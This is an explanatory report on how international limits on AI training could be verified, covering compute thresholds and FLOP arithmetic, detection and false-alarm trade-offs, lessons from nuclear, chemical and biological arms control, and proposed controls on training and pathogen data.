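# Verifying limits on AI development when data, compute and expertise are widely available

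## What a limit on AI development restricts, and what it means to verify one

A limit on AI development is a rule about how far anyone may develop advanced AI systems or what methods they may use. A company can set one for itself, and a parliament can write one into law. A limit agreed between rival governments is harder to verify, because each government has to judge whether the other is complying without having authority over the other's companies or laboratories. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI have drafted several such agreements, but governments have so far concluded none.

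Most people drafting limits on AI development restrict what goes into a model, above all computing power, because nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to verify a limit on dangerous abilities themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that present methods for examining a model's inner workings cannot reliably establish its properties for an outside party.

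### What goes into a model

Developing an AI model requires data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a model, including the network's design and the training method, and they exist as papers and computer code. Skilled people choose the data, write and choose the algorithms, and run the training. Compute is the processing power needed to run the algorithms. It comes from AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which operators install by the thousand in data centres.

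Developers use compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, chips process data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, while running a single copy takes only a few chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that, because of this difference, rules on use alone would not prevent the worst harms. Copies are hard to find and easy to pass on, and thieves can steal the weights of models that developers keep private. Most proposed limits therefore apply to training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used the main training run as their test case but acknowledged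 that agreements might later have to cover inference, or the further training that follows the main run.

People who argue about which input to control often confuse three properties. An input is scarce if little of it exists compared with what a violator would need. Its supply is concentrated if few firms or countries make it. Its use is detectable if it leaves traces an outsider can observe.

AI chips are plentiful, but their production depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about two thousand times the roughly 10,000 that are enough for a large training run. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet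 lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Large computing sites are easier to detect than small ones. A site with the processing speed of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough for a satellite to photograph, while the equivalent of a hundred H100s fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

Each property supports a different kind of control. Concentration lets inspectors count chips as they leave the factory, but it doesn't help with chips already sold. Detectability helps inspectors find a large site wherever its chips came from. Only scarcity would let them tolerate small leaks, and chips are not scarce.

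Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI development on how easy they are to control. Compute scored high on detectability, concentration of supply, quantifiability (how well one can measure it) and excludability (how well its holder can keep others from using it). Data and algorithms scored low on detectability. Anyone can easily copy a published method, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people scored in the middle, except on quantifiability, where they scored low because talent is hard to compare. These ratings are judgements, and Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, skews the comparison. Still, the contrast between compute and algorithms has a physical basis, because two people can't use the same processor time, while any number can use the same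 algorithm at once.

### From parameters and chips to FLOP

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed.) For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, which for this purpose means the weights, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six comes from counting. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone may download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

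6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

One can also start from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. It puts the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10^15. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) then give:

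10^4 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is somewhat less than Llama 3.1 405B took.

An inspector can use the two routes to check each other. The developer could misstate the number of parameters and tokens, but the inspector can count chips and days, although utilisation still needs measuring. If the two totals differ widely, the developer needs to explain why.

Small disagreements over how much compute a training run used prove little, because the Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%. A run reported in good faith at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have passed 10^25. The total also depends on what the parties agree to count. Under the EU guidelines, a developer includes the compute spent on generating private synthetic data (training material that a model writes), even for samples that it discards. The developer leaves out exploratory research, safety evaluations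 and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. A small model can therefore owe its ability to far more computation than its own total includes, and a treaty that used this definition would have to limit the parent model separately.

### Where laws and proposals draw the line

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, or the size of cluster, above which a rule applies. The legal thresholds in the table below trigger duties to report, document or test, but none forbids a training run. Bans appear only in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), a "pause button" regime by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

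| Source of the rule | Threshold | Effect above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification, evaluation, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and reporting duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded January 2025 |
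| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 operations | Federal duties on developers | Bill before the House |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Ban | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | Monitoring | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban (licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s) | Proposal |
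| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban (licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s) | Proposal |

The EU figure may change. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act as amended to July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25 but requires the Commission to revise it when technology makes that necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

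California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Congress has enacted no national equivalent. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on 2 December that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

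The compute threshold in the loosest proposed ban is a thousand times higher than in the strictest, so the number of chips inspectors would have to look for varies just as widely. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000 H100s, one of 10^25 takes 3,200, and one of 10^24 takes 320. A violator willing to train for longer needs fewer chips. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, and about five years to reach 10^24.

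Caps on speed instead limit how quickly a developer can accumulate compute. A cluster held to Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s would need about 290 days at the same utilisation to reach his limit of 10^27 FLOP, which gives others time to notice. However, no figure stays safe permanently, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

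Monitoring means gathering observations, such as camera footage from a data centre, electricity readings or satellite pictures. Verification means one party using such evidence to judge whether another is keeping a commitment. Scher and Thiergart define verification tools as those that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Enforcement is the response to a detected violation, such as a diplomatic protest, sanctions or the closure of a site. A regime can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, inspectors may prove a breach that no government is willing to punish.

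Verification usually starts from a declaration. Suppose a government reports five data centres, each with 10,000 H100s, and lists the work they did. Inspectors then have to check what nuclear safeguards call the correctness and completeness of the declaration. It is correct if what it states is true, meaning that the sites hold 50,000 chips and the chips did the listed work. A correct declaration is still incomplete if it leaves something out, such as a sixth data centre.

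Correctness is easier to verify, because inspectors have a site to visit and records to test. They also don't have to check everything. Over 90 days, a site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 6.9 million of them at 40% utilisation. Once inspectors confirm that more than 68% of the hours were not used for such a run, too few remain for one at that site. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. In practice, inspectors would want a wider margin, since a cheat might reach higher utilisation or combine the leftover hours of several sites.

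Checking completeness has no such stopping point, because when inspectors find no sixth site, there may be none or they may have searched badly.

Since neither question has a certain answer, the quality of a check depends on two probabilities. Detection probability is the chance that the check reveals a violation when there is one. The false alarm rate is the chance that it flags a party that has complied. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, but the result illustrates why a detection probability means little without the size of site it refers to.

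False alarms matter because far more sites comply with the limit than violate it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. If there are 10,000 and ten of them hide a forbidden cluster, a check with a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% would flag nine of the ten, along with about 100 compliant sites. Each false alarm would require an inspection and perhaps cause a diplomatic quarrel. Adding a second, independent check that can raise the alarm on its own increases both detection and false alarms. Two such checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch three quarters.

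### Three tasks for a regime based on compute

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of such a regime into three tasks. The first is to keep new chips within the regime by following each one from the factory to a monitored site. The second is to find existing chips in hidden places and either monitor or dismantle them. The third is to check that declared chips are not used for anything the agreement forbids. The first two tasks serve completeness, and the third serves correctness. The division covers AI chips built for data centres but not consumer graphics cards, and it does not specify how governments should respond to a breach.

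The tasks depend on one another. If the tracking of new chips worked perfectly, the hidden chips would be a fixed stock from before the agreement, and inspectors could hope to find them all eventually. If tracking missed some new chips, the hidden stock could keep growing, and the search would never end. Checks on declared chips, however thorough, cover only the compute that owners chose to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds come down, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more such buildings to confuse them with.

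## How limits on scarce and common materials are verified

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have spent more than half a century checking whether states' declarations of their nuclear material are correct and complete. They work mostly under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all but five member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that they track material because obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both metals are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

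Neither reason applies to the ingredients of a nerve agent or a biological weapon. Factories and laboratories everywhere use these ingredients for ordinary work, but governments still banned the weapons. Comparing the three regimes helps show how much scarcity contributes to verification and what inspectors can do without it.

### Nuclear safeguards, step by step

The process starts with a declaration. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty agrees to safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and then regular accounts of what the facility holds. The main document is the physical inventory listing, which itemises the type, quantity, location and form of all nuclear material in a facility or an accounting zone within it (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

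Inspectors then count items, weigh containers and take samples for laboratory analysis. They can also identify the isotopes in a closed container from the energy of the gamma rays it gives off. Because the operator's instruments produce most of the figures, inspectors test those too, for example by having the operator measure a standard whose content the IAEA already knows.

Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors put seals on containers they have checked and point cameras at places where material could move. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing leaving, the earlier measurement still stands. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but the 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists lost or damaged seals and refusal of access to inspectors as possible anomalies that the agency has to resolve.

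Inspectors compare the facility's records with the state's reports and check both against the material on site. The 2022 edition, which describes the IAEA's current practice, lists ways an operator could cheat, such as understating deliveries, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors leave. Visits at short notice make borrowing harder.

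The last step is evaluation at headquarters. According to Krawec, analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and information from other sources, including news, scientific papers and other governments. About once a year they draw a conclusion about each state. Krawec attributes the system's reliability to this cross-checking, since a false account has to agree with sources the state doesn't control to go undetected.

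The IAEA's conclusion about a country covers only what that country's safeguards agreement covers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities in 2024. All three countries have nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their agreements apply only to particular facilities and materials, so the finding, though true, does not cover their weapons programmes.

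### How much, and how soon

To plan inspections, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material would matter and how quickly someone could use it. It measures the amount in significant quantities, each roughly what a state would need to make one bomb, including material lost in manufacturing. It measures speed by conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into metal bomb components. The table combines the IAEA's 2022 figures for both with its 2001 timeliness goals, or target detection times.

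| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
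| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals apply to states where the IAEA has not yet ruled out undeclared activities, and it may set longer ones for other states. Even under the strictest goal of one month, a state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish components within ten days, well before the month was up. However, the ten-day estimate assumes that every workshop is ready and excludes transport and final assembly.

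### What accounting can detect

Accounting is simple at a power reactor because the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, as they could count AI chips. If an assembly is missing, there has been a mistake or a theft. Bulk plants, which enrich uranium, separate plutonium from spent fuel or make new fuel, handle nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* ranks these plants as the hardest for the IAEA to safeguard.

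For a bulk plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 390 kg in its final stocktaking:

MUF = 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 390 = 10 kg

An apparent loss of ten kilograms is more than a significant quantity, but it may be only measurement error. The IAEA expects a measurement error of 1% when a plant that separates plutonium balances its accounts, a figure it derived from operating experience in the 1970s. For 8,000 kg of plutonium, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is the standard deviation, the typical size of a discrepancy caused by error alone. If the errors are normally distributed, about one year in three would show an apparent loss or gain of more than 80 kg even if no plutonium were missing.

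Under the IAEA's statistical targets, a yearly balance at such a plant could reliably detect only very large thefts. In 2001 the IAEA usually set its false alarm rate at 5% or less and counted a 90% chance of detection as high. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any measured loss below about 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations). Stealing 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take around 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs, before the chance reached 90%.

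Balancing the accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. Each balance covers a twelfth of the year's throughput, so the standard deviation falls to about 6.7 kg, and inspectors would have about a one in three chance of detecting 8 kg taken within a single month. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a plant with no theft would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also take the 8 kg over a year, at two thirds of a kilogram a month, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Adding up the twelve balances detects this about 10% of the time if the errors vary at random. Detection is less likely if a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, because those errors don't cancel.

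According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded as early as 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. An undated analysis on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concluded that better design could make it possible to meet the goals for slow thefts at a plant handling 1,500 kg a year, but that inspectors would need some additional capability at plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg. With better instruments alone, detecting the loss of 8 kg in a yearly balance with 90% probability would require reducing the measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

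Even with a scarce material, inspectors can't rely on counting alone. They also need cameras, seals and checks on the plant's layout to show that nothing could have left by an unmeasured route.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

All these measures assume that the material is at a site the inspectors know about. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at undeclared sites. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms gave them far wider access. Special UN teams then destroyed it, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk. He adds that in the 1990s the IAEA also found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

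The IAEA's authority already formally covered undeclared material, but it had concentrated on declared sites and had little information about anything else. In 1993 it began a reform programme intended to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures needed legal powers that existing agreements did not give, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted the model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept.

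A state with an Additional Protocol tells the IAEA about much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and certain places that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of material that the state never reported. According to Baker, they also follow up on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share. The protocol makes such visits politically much easier to arrange.

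The IAEA decides where to look by working out the routes a state could take to obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. In one route from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the state takes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the product to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors can expose such a route by finding any one of its steps.

The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use if it finds no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites or of undeclared material anywhere in the country. It calls this the "broader conclusion" and first drew it in 1999. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

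Baker found no known major failure of safeguards where an Additional Protocol was in force. The weaker safeguards used before the protocol repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each weapons programme was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. The record since then is encouraging, but it rests on few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count violations that remain secret. Joining the protocol is voluntary. It was in force in 140 states when Robichaud wrote, and a government that planned to cheat would have good reason to stay out.

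Even if inspectors could detect every violation, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would still allow states to enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes. As Robichaud points out in Asterisk, a patient state can therefore come very close to a weapon without committing a violation that inspectors could detect.

### Chemical weapons: a ban defined by purpose

The chemical industry produces thousands of tonnes of substances that could poison people or be used to make poisons. No agency could track all of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research into protection against toxic chemicals, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

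This definition covers even common and newly invented substances. Chlorine, for example, is legal when used to treat water but counts as a weapon when put in a bomb. Because inspectors can't observe purpose directly, the convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which implements the convention, receives declarations that vary with the schedule and the tonnage.

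| Group | Examples | Civilian use | Yearly amount above which a state must declare a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | 100 g, with no more than 1 tonne in the whole country at any time |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Limited | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale | 30 tonnes |
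| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Very large-scale | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The thresholds are higher for chemicals with more civilian uses, because a low threshold on a common chemical would produce more declarations than the agency could handle. Small amounts therefore escape notice, yet the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used only a few litres of impure sarin to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The higher thresholds are suited only to detecting a state that is building an arsenal.

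OPCW inspectors visit declared plants to check that the activities match the declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member may demand one at any location in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse, although it may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

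This is a stronger right of access than the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA, yet no government used it in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risks revealing its intelligence sources, and looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention worked best for weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified their destruction. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

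Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention worked much less well for concealed weapons than for declared ones. Libya declared its stockpile in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported mustard gas shells that he had kept back. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former spy with a Novichok nerve agent, a type not then listed in the convention's schedules. The British government identified the attackers as Russian agents, and Russia denied involvement. In 2019, the convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

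In all three countries, the evidence came from a change of government or from the victims and sites of attacks. No routine factory visit is publicly known to have exposed a secret weapons programme. Such visits may still have deterred governments from using declared plants for such programmes, but the record would not show this.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines its ban by purpose. Members may not develop or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no list of controlled agents, no inspectors and no agency to verify compliance. Since 1987 members have been expected to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many don't submit them, and nobody checks the ones that are submitted. A government that suspects a breach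 can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments named to administer the convention's paperwork, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. It did so partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this but had no right to inspect. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

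After the Gulf War, a UN commission with powers that no treaty body has ever had searched Iraq for biological weapons, and for four years it could not prove that Iraq had made any. It then found from trade records that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, in the late 1980s. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and about 17 tonnes were unaccounted for. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

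The inspectors had in effect drawn up a material balance for a common product. This worked because foreign suppliers kept records and civilian demand was tiny, so a discrepancy of many tonnes could not be measurement error. In a country that had a large pharmaceutical industry or made its own growth medium, the same 17-tonne discrepancy might have gone unnoticed.

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating to add declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial secrets and its own biodefence research.

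### Vaynman and Volpe's explanation

Both American objections fit a theory that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe set out in "Dual Use Deception" (2023). They argue that nearly every military technology has civilian uses, so having them can't alone explain why governments manage to limit some technologies and not others. They explain the difference by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, given how the technology looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

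Verification needs close inspection when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, but close inspection reveals a great deal unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread. Either problem is manageable alone, but together they create what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
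| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection or a narrow scope: nuclear and chemical technology | Dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some in more than one period. Of the five that fell in the dead zone, only biotechnology became the subject of an arms control agreement while it was there. Because the technologies differ so much, the comparison can't rule out other causes. Vaynman and Volpe also relied on their own judgment of how distinguishable and how integrated each technology was.

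The technologies that changed category are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos while space rockets still launched from large open pads, and the United States reached missile agreements without demanding inspections.

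Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. When the two powers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, they included no provisions for inspecting satellites, which they could then tell apart from orbiting weapons. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to destroy it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Changing relations between the two powers don't easily explain this failure, because they signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stuck.

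The nuclear regime fits the theory well. The same enrichment plant can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to verify how it is used. Governments accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal nuclear technology, but that they raised no wider military objection.

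The chemical convention is a harder case, since few technologies are as widespread as industrial chemistry. Vaynman and Volpe class chemistry as a technology with few uses because chemical weapons had only a narrow role in armed forces, and they assume that governments worry more about military secrets than commercial ones. If civilian use counted equally, chemistry would belong in the dead zone and the convention would contradict the theory. The convention's history supports a modest version of their claim. Chemical companies won limits on inspections to protect trade secrets, but widespread civilian use did not prevent inspections altogether.

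Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors better than it explains why the treaty exists. Under the theory, a dead zone should contain no agreements, yet they count this treaty as support because of its verification problems. That is reasonable if the theory is about whether governments can reach agreements they can check. But governments also sign unverified bans on weapons they don't much want. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, though the Soviet leadership evidently saw more.

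Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest agreements that limit how states behave instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their cases include weapons and the vehicles that carry them but exclude components such as microprocessors, so they did not test controls on chips.

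A compute threshold would apply to civilian and military training alike, so inspectors would need to establish how large a training run was but not what the model was for. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly limits each state to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, even for permitted purposes. Inspection would still be difficult because the same data centres also process the private work of companies and governments.

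## Limits on data, research and skilled people

Developers can build more capable models without exceeding a compute threshold if skilled people improve their data and algorithms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose banning certain research as well as large training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Two of them, Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett, have also written separate papers on whether governments could enforce such a ban, so many of the estimates below come from people who favour one.

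### Text for general-purpose models

General-purpose models learn mostly from text, which anyone can collect from the web. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of high-quality human-written text is about 4 × 10^14 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 4% as many tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, its training text would take up about 62 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives.

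Inspectors would have almost nothing to look for. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so a material balance like the IAEA's would never show anything missing.

Developers may still run short of text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that at some point between 2026 and 2032 models would train on datasets about as large as the entire stock of public text. But this shortage doesn't help an inspector, because one developer's use of a text doesn't stop others from using it. Developers can also add model-written text, although *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* warns that such text lacks the linguistic diversity of human writing.

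Proposed limits therefore apply to what goes into a particular training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that a treaty could cap the share of AI-generated text in the training data, restrict which models may produce that text, or restrict the subjects the data covers. In one of his examples, at most 5% of the data could be computer code, so that the model doesn't become good enough at programming to do AI research.

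To check such a rule, inspectors would need a record of the training data, proof that the model was trained on that data, and a way to sort the data into permitted and forbidden kinds. Software can already do some of the sorting. The proof is harder to obtain. Scher points to methods that other researchers proposed in 2023 but says they need more work before inspectors could use them.

Percentage limits can also permit large amounts of data. For a dataset the size of Llama's, 5% is 780 billion tokens, more than twice the 300 billion that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A review of training data can also cover only the training that inspectors know about.

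### Biological data

Limits look more workable for a few kinds of specialised data, especially measurements that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Producing these measurements takes laboratories, money and expertise, and much of the most worrying data doesn't exist yet. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI models trained on biological data (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, 2026).

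Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed, with access logs and download limits |
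| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users only |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results would leave. If they trained a model on the most hazardous material, its weights would stay inside. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records in a similar way, but nobody has shown that the method works for large AI training runs.

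The case for these controls rests on how much a model's abilities depend on particular data, and the evidence is mixed. When developers left viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, also did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded related data, but its predictions improved when researchers trained it further on some of the missing sequences.

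That result supports controlling data at the source rather than relying on each developer to exclude it from training. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that anyone can add the missing knowledge to an open-weight model if the data is still on the web, and that nobody can recall data from the web.

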